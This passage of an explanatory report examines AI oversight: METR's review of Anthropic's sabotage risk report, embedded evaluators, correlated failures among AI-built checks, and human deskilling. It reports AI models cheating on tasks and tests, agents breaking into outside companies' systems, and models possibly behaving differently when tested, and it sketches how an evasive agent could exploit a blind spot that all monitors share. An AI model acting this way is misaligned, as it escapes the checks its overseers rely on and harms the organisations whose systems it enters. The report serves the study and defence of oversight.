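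People chose the problem and wrote the rubric for scoring the results, and the agents designed every experiment. Because correct answers exist, researchers can measure how well a method performs without relying on the agents' account of it. Anthropic's June article does not explain the winning method or give evidence of whether the researchers could have explained it themselves.

A good score is enough only for using the method on the same models and the same kind of question. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the large ones that Anthropic offers to customers. Researchers who know why a method works can often predict where it will stop working and change it accordingly. If they know only its score, they have to test it again in each new setting.

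Such a test may be impossible in the setting that matters most, where people might someday rely on weak supervisors because no one knows the correct answers. The experiment needed those answers to calculate the ceiling. Without them, people could not tell whether a method had recovered 20 per cent of the gap or 97. Their confidence would have to come from understanding the method, or from tests on easier questions combined with a good argument that the harder ones are similar.

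The experiment is still some of the better evidence that AI can strengthen control. The agents made progress on a supervision problem, people controlled the measurement, and the failure to transfer was detected. A company that used agents this way but also let them write the rubric would give up the part of the work that made the result auditable.

### What METR could verify

All the figures so far come from the companies themselves, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, has examined some of Anthropic's claims. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own.

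METR could test Opus 4.6 directly. While measuring how long a software task the model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which it cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although METR used different methods for the two. METR relied on Anthropic for information about the company's training and internal tests. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages that the public version leaves out, and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also answered more than two dozen questions.

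Some of the answers changed METR's view of the evidence. Anthropic had used a language model to scan Claude's training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. This largely settled METR's doubt, but METR was taking Anthropic's word for both the failure and the check.

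Anthropic also told METR that one set of experiments, on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. The model was probably less capable at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An error that made the model look less capable than it was would have been just as hard for METR to find from the documents.

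METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It was unsure about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's assessment. The model might recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that other people had found. METR also criticised the survey of 16 employees. Five had first answered that a model able to replace an entry-level researcher was likely within three months or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

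METR agreed partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. But a few weeks of use reveal little about rare failures, or about the tests that Opus 4.6 helped to debug, because a faulty test causes no incident that the public could see.

A mutual confidentiality agreement also let Anthropic require redactions to METR's review or veto the whole review, a power that METR said it aimed to remove in future. METR rephrased one minor point about how Anthropic had changed its training, and reported that this did not affect any major conclusion. Even so, a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because the absence of a damning review is less reassuring if a company can block the worst ones.

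Anthropic also revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10 per cent to nearly all of it. By August, Anthropic reported that a monitor checked every agent action on its most-used internal platform. This was a move in the direction METR had recommended, though the two figures may cover different systems and nothing published shows that METR's advice led to the change.

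METR also advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important reviews such as the scan of training tasks, ideally with people verifying the judgements, so that one model's mistake would be less likely to pass unnoticed. It further recommended that the company attack its own review processes, including the monitoring of Claude Code and the review of code changes, to find out what they miss. Those attacks would give Anthropic a measure of how likely a check is to find a problem when there is one, which is the figure that matters most to an auditor.

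### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has since moved from reviewing documents to investigating incidents. With Redwood Research, another non-profit, it documented how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. It then began investigating incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR proposes that investigators read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. They need help from inside the company for the last two.

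Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his company's commitment on 12 September as the first step of a plan to slow the pace of AI progress. As Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic intends to let people from several organisations see internal processes, systems and data much as its own employees do. They could watch a model during training and ask staff why they had made a decision, whereas ordinary outside testers see only the finished model.

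The first organisation Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator who depends on a company for other contracts might be able to find a fault but have a reason to understate it. Tom's Guide notes that the arrangements are voluntary, which leaves the companies considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they can see.

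Anthropic's agreement with METR avoids some of these problems. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. This arrangement is substantially more independent than the March review.

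The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six find. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer people able to check the evaluators' reasoning.

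METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. Shortly before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

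Anthropic compares the arrangement to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish. The parallel is closer on knowledge, because an examiner who sits beside the traders can learn how the bank's risk models work and ask for a calculation with different assumptions. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong.

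Six people cannot read the work of 30,000 agents, which is 5,000 agents per person. They can concentrate on a few important safeguards, test them on cases that neither Anthropic's staff nor Claude has written, and compare the results with what the company believes. They will probably also need AI to search the records, and the most readily available model in Anthropic's offices is Claude. METR's advice in March to use several different models and have people verify the models' judgements applies equally to its own investigators.

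## Why several AI-built checks can fail together

METR's advice to use several different models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If two checks miss exactly the same faults, the second catches nothing new, although the company still counts it as a safeguard.

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together for the same reason. A power station may keep three pumps so that it can survive the loss of two, but one flood can stop all three. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975. In software, a spare copy of a program gives no protection against its bugs, because every copy contains the same ones.

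### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One response was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input. Supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Airbus already used a pair of such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

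*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had corrected after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

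The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than one input in 100. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, far too many to be chance, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so location did not explain the overlap. They suspected that some parts of a problem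 are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students argued that the experiment tested a casual way of working rather than N-version programming itself. They thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small, and suspected that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered use. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

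In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group's programs had failed more often than their own wherever the group had published failure rates. For its latest experiment, the group had counted identical faults but had not reported whether the programs failed on the same inputs. This matters because some of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test whether programs failed independently and, according to the reply, also rejected that hypothesis.

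As Knight and Leveson had said themselves, the critics were right that one small program cannot show what holds for all software. The critics' conjecture remained open because nobody had run a controlled comparison of loose and rigorous development.

Voting also helped considerably in the experiment. By the reply's figures, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have correctly expected an improvement but overestimated it by a factor of roughly 40. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for the most critical software, where failures must be extremely rare.

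### How often language models make the same mistake

The 27 students had studied separately. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers sometimes train one model on the output of another, so there is reason to expect the models' errors to overlap more than the students' did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Some agreement is unsurprising because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But one Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly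 stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed.

When one model grades another, it will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41).

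To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues had to separate shared mistakes from the agreement that any two accurate models show. They built on a simpler score, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "observed" is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, the expected share is 82 per cent. If they match on 91 per cent, the score is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

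Among 130 models, this score rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. If this trend continues, AI checks will lose some of their independence as people come to rely on them more. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, though Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models in both studies are now much less capable than the best models.

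Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, came closer to repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment, using 224 programming problems and twelve language models in place of the students. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 tests out of 20 and another fails 5, the expected number of shared failures is one (4 × 5 / 20). On average, about 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, rising to 72 per cent on extreme inputs such as the largest the problem allows. A vote among three programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all three programs, the figure was only 27 per cent. Asking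 a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

The stronger models in this study failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, which fits poorly with the trend towards similar mistakes. The two studies measure different things (which wrong option a model picks, and which tests a program fails), so it remains unclear whether better models will build checkers that are more alike.

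### The beta-factor model

An engineer deciding how many checks to use has to estimate how many faults will get past all of them. Safety engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries commonly use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each check's misses is common to all the checks and that the rest are independent. If each of *n* checks misses a share *q* of faults, the share that gets past all of them is roughly β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

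In an illustrative case, a company has three AI-built checks that each miss 10 per cent of faults, and an alarm from any one is enough to stop a fault. If the checks fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of faults get through. If all three share 30 per cent of their misses (β = 0.3), the figure is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3.0 per cent, thirty times as many. A fourth AI check would hardly change this, because all four would still miss the same 3 per cent.

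Suppose the company replaces one AI check with an independent human auditor who misses half of all faults. She is five times as likely as the AI check to miss a given fault, and the paper figure worsens to 0.5 per cent. But she catches half of the faults that both remaining AI checks miss, so the real figure improves to (0.03 + 0.07²) × 0.5, or about 1.7 per cent. The choice depends on β:

| Share of misses common to all AI checks (β) | Faults that get past three AI checks | Faults that get past two AI checks and the auditor |
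|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.07 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 3.0% | 1.7% |

When β is above about 0.07, the auditor is the better choice, even though her record looks much worse than that of the check she replaces.

A company could estimate β by planting faults. If each check misses about 100 of 1,000 planted faults and 30 get past all three, β is about 30/100, or 0.3. The company has to count these joint misses directly. If three checks each miss 50 of 100 faults, and every pair has 25 misses in common, the number that all three miss could still be anything from 0 to 25. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes the general point that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail at once.

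Chen also measured this directly. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17, about 5 per cent. The best model failed on about 16 per cent, so roughly a third of its errors were common to every model. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five, nearly half of the best model's errors, though five is a very small number.

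On multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, Chen found none that every model missed. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. When dozens of models guess among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share. Finding an unknown bug in a program is more like answering without options. These results make a β of 0.3 plausible, but they concern models that solve problems, and a company would have to measure β for its own monitors and reviewers.

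### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the auditor examines every case. If she has time for only a tenth of them and finds half of the faults there, she misses 95 per cent of all faults. Replacing an AI check with her would then let 3.3 per cent of faults through, slightly more than the three AI checks do alone. With β at 0.3, she has to catch at least 13 per cent of all faults for the replacement to let fewer through. If the company instead kept all three AI checks and added her as a fourth, about 1.5 per cent would get through, provided she examined every case.

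Her errors must also be independent of the AI's. The faults that all the AI checks miss may be the hardest to see, in which case she will probably catch fewer than half of them. But if she still finds half of the other faults, the exchange is worthwhile as long as she catches more than about 7 per cent of the ones all the AI checks miss.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, although every additional check that can stop work on its own will produce more of them. It also leaves out faults that two AI checks miss and the third catches. A company with real test results could instead count each combination of misses separately.

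The least safe assumption is that faults arrive at random. An AI agent trying to avoid detection could look for a kind of action that all the checks miss and use only that. Nearly everything it tried would then get through, and the 3 per cent figure would be far too optimistic. Against such an agent, whether the checks share a gap matters much more than how many ordinary faults fall into it.

### When a human check stops being independent

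An auditor can reach her own conclusions and still share the AI's errors if an AI decides what she sees. Suppose the model behind the other checks writes the summaries she works from, and the summaries leave out the faults that those checks all miss. She still finds half of the rest, but about 3.2 per cent of faults (0.03 + 0.07² × 0.5) now get through. Keeping the third AI check would have caught slightly more faults, even though the company can now truthfully report that a person reviews every case.

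Safeguards can lose their independence gradually, without anyone deciding on it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI developer that they reconstructed from public documents. They concluded that ordinary variation in how people work can erode the independence of safeguards even when no single control fails. One risk they name is automation bias in code review, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily. They had no data from inside a company, so their analysis describes how independence can be lost but doesn't establish how often this happens.

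An auditor loses very little independence by asking a model to plot data that she has chosen, if she can check a few of the points. Relying on the model becomes dangerous when its mistakes could hide a fault from her. She stays more independent if she selects the cases herself, reads the original records and writes down her verdict before she sees the model's. Her employer could test this by planting faults that the AI checks are known to miss, then comparing how many she finds with and without her usual tools.

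Even an auditor who uses no AI may share some of AI's blind spots. Knight and Leveson's students were human, and language models learn largely from what people have written. Goel and colleagues mention earlier research in which image-recognition systems trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. The example depends heavily on how often a human auditor and a language model overlook the same fault in a safeguard, which none of these studies measured.

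### Models from different developers

Buying checks from several AI developers is cheaper than hiring auditors, and it helps somewhat. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, votes that mixed models achieved 44 per cent of the possible gain, compared with about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when the same model was trained twice from different random starting points, the resulting judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A company such as Anthropic, where a Claude model reviews code written mostly by Claude, could benefit from adding a second developer's model.

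But whether two models share a developer is a poor guide to how independent their errors are. Other things being equal, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different developers in one dataset, and 7 points more often in the other. On a hard test, Chen found an error correlation of 0.40 within model families and 0.38 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The correlation between different models' errors was about 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones (30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59)).

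Pairs of models differ much more than these averages suggest. In the programming experiment, the least similar pair scored 0.8 for shared failures, where zero means the models fail independently, and a pair of weaker models scored 2.4. A company would therefore do better to test candidate models on the same planted faults and choose models that seldom miss the same ones.

A company that uses several models to check its AI also has to decide what to do when they disagree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If the company follows the majority, it will miss correct warnings that only a minority of the models give. It could investigate every objection instead, but its staff would then have to spend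 time on false warnings and know enough to distinguish them from correct ones.

Different models can also fail together because people give them the same flawed specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of models judges software against a specification that none of them wrote or can question. If a company's definition of data theft leaves out error reports sent to a supplier, three monitors from three developers may all miss data stolen that way. Someone outside the system has to check whether the definition is right. The paper also recommends remeasuring the correlation between the models' errors whenever a developer updates one of them, since two models that made different mistakes last year may make the same ones now.

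## What happens to human skill when a machine takes over

A human auditor who finds half of the faults that AI checks miss can be more useful than another AI check, but only while she can still find them. If AI does most of the checking, she gets less practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

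Engineers often automate a plant because people are slow and make mistakes. They automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge's central irony is that taking over requires unusual skill, but automation has removed the daily work that kept the operator skilled.

An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the controls like a beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether it has a fault or he misjudged his last adjustment.

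Operators' knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

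Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Companies also install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge its decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. An engineer who reviews a safety monitor written by a more capable AI model is in much the same position.

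Bainbridge ran no experiment and did not estimate how much skill operators lose or how quickly. Later researchers have tried to measure this in pilots, doctors and programmers.

### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with and without three kinds of automation: the autopilot, which moves the controls; the flight director, which shows the pilot how to move them; and the flight management computer, which handles navigation.

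The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Yet when the pilots approached the airport area with both off, they left their course on only one of 48 occasions and strayed from their assigned altitude on five. They did not perform significantly differently with the autopilot on. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a pilot has to climb away quickly. In one of the two manual conditions, they missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32.

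The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer, which none of them had kept in practice at. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on their charts. Four read an altitude from the chart aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight up to date is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the worrying problems appeared there.

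The researchers also disabled the warning system and gave the pilots false instrument readings. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. An auditor who notices an odd result likewise still has to find out what caused it.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and it did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers. Any pilot might have made some of the errors at an unfamiliar airport with a copilot instructed not to offer advice. An earlier experiment gives firmer evidence that thinking skills fade faster than manual ones. Casner and colleagues recount that in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled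 the aircraft surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by following the flight closely while the computer navigates. It is also possible that pilots who are weak at navigation find the flight harder to follow and so pay less attention.

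Software auditing is almost entirely mental work and involves little that is like the hand-flying the pilots retained. If engineers lose skills the way pilots do, they need to practice auditing often to keep the skill.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

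Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. Allowing for the margin of error, the six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

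In a comment quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Ahmad, of University College London, called the finding by Budzyń and colleagues the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods it compared. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

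Detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher, which surprised the researchers. Chance could explain part of this, because a centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will tend to have a more ordinary three months afterwards, whether or not it introduces AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Scientific American reported the researchers' explanation that continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused. A doctor used to seeing a box appear around each growth may search less carefully without it, despite still being able to search well. The result for the patient is the same as if the doctor had lost the skill, but the remedy is different.

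A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting decline in doctors' detection of growths after they used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

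For the experienced doctors, the margin of error puts the true rate after AI between about 23 and 31 per cent. That makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one nearly as large. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived, but that study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too.

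Both the Polish and the Norwegian results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. Engineers who use AI every day are in the same position as the Polish doctors, so it would be little help to their company if their skills returned a few months after they gave AI up.

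### Developers learning something new

The doctors and pilots had learned their jobs before the machines arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were learning with AI from the start. They did the work through a research programme at Anthropic. Because they assigned participants at random, their evidence about cause is stronger than that of the pilot or colonoscopy studies.

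In one experiment, 52 software developers worked on two short tasks that required Trio, a library (ready-made code that programmers build on) for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete answer, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Both groups had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested their understanding of the library's concepts and their ability to read and find errors in code that used it.

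The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. A gap this large would arise by luck about 1 time in 100. Those with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

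The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, which are closest to an auditor's work. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned by solving those errors.

They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant:

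| How participants used the AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
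| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These participants averaged about 51 per cent, so the developers without AI must have averaged roughly 66 per cent. Those who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as people who had no AI, in about the same time. The two who had the AI write code and then questioned it did even better, but two people are far too few to support a recommendation.

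The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that one way of using it causes more learning. People who are curious about how code works may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how each participant uses the assistant.

The session took about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and had no need to know Trio afterwards. An engineer who will maintain a system for years has more reason to learn it. On the other hand, the assistant was a chat program built on GPT-4o, an older model, and participants had to describe what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need less input from people, to reduce learning further, but they did not test this.

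### Losing a skill and never learning it

Bainbridge had foreseen both problems. She noted the concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. All 16 of Casner's pilots had also trained thoroughly in hand-flying before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results might not hold for pilots who train differently.

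A company can detect a lost skill by comparing people's results with their earlier ones, as the colonoscopy researchers did. This doesn't work for an engineer who never learned to audit without AI, because she has no earlier results. She may still have some idea of what she is missing. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some said they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

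The two problems also call for different remedies. Someone who once had a skill may need only a refresher, while someone who never had it needs the original training and a teacher who can still do the work. Suppose a company has 20 engineers who learned to write monitors by hand. Each year two of them leave, and the company replaces them with newcomers who have only ever worked with AI. After five years, half the team can write a monitor unaided, and after ten years nobody can. No individual has forgotten anything, so tests that track each person's skill over time would show no decline.

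There is little field evidence yet of how common this is. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise in a field that demands elite skill, found that newer groups of learners practised differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI use. Established users taking up AI did not account for the difference. However, the study's tests do not establish that AI caused the difference, and the study relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence.

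### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Pilots and doctors use automation to help with work they know how to do, but the supervisor of an AI agent mostly approves its steps and reads its reports. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this job wears down the abilities it requires.

This position paper, published in August, draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments. Its best-supported part is about how people supervise agents now. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers trust an agent to follow its stated plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also become less familiar with the code they review, which makes even simple faults harder for them to find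 and fix.

Mitchell and colleagues infer that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability from these observations and from studies of other kinds of automation, including research that links AI use to weaker critical thinking. They describe no study that tested supervisors' unaided skill before and after months of overseeing agents. Boredom and tiredness could explain much of the poor supervision, and people recover from those with rest. Supervisors might also gain skills, such as a feel for the mistakes agents typically make, that would offset part of any loss.

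Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on whether people approve of their output. If tired supervisors approve any report that reads well, training will reward reports that read well, and the next supervisors will have even less reason to look closely. Evidence supports some of the links, since users tend to prefer models that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and offer no data showing that the whole loop operates.

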